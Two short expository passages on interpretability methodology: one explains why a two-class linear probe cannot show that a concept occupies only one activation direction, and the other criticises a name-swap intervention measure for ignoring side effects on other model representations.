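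A linear probe can't replace this test. A linear probe for two classes always reduces the activation vector to one number before classifying it, so it uses a single direction even when it has access to every dimension. Nabi reports that a single direction separated reasoning prompts from factual ones as well as a probe with all 1,024 dimensions did, but this doesn't show that the concept occupies only one dimension. To find out whether it occupies more, we would have to erase that direction and test whether a new probe could still detect the concept.

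The last check would test whether the swap changes anything else the model represents about the sentence. After the order of the names is swapped, the model should still represent who the two people are and what they found. Sutter and colleagues' measure can't detect such side effects, because it compares only two possible outputs, the first tokens of the two names. A swap that made an unrelated word the most likely continuation would still count as a success if it also made the right name more likely than the wrong one.
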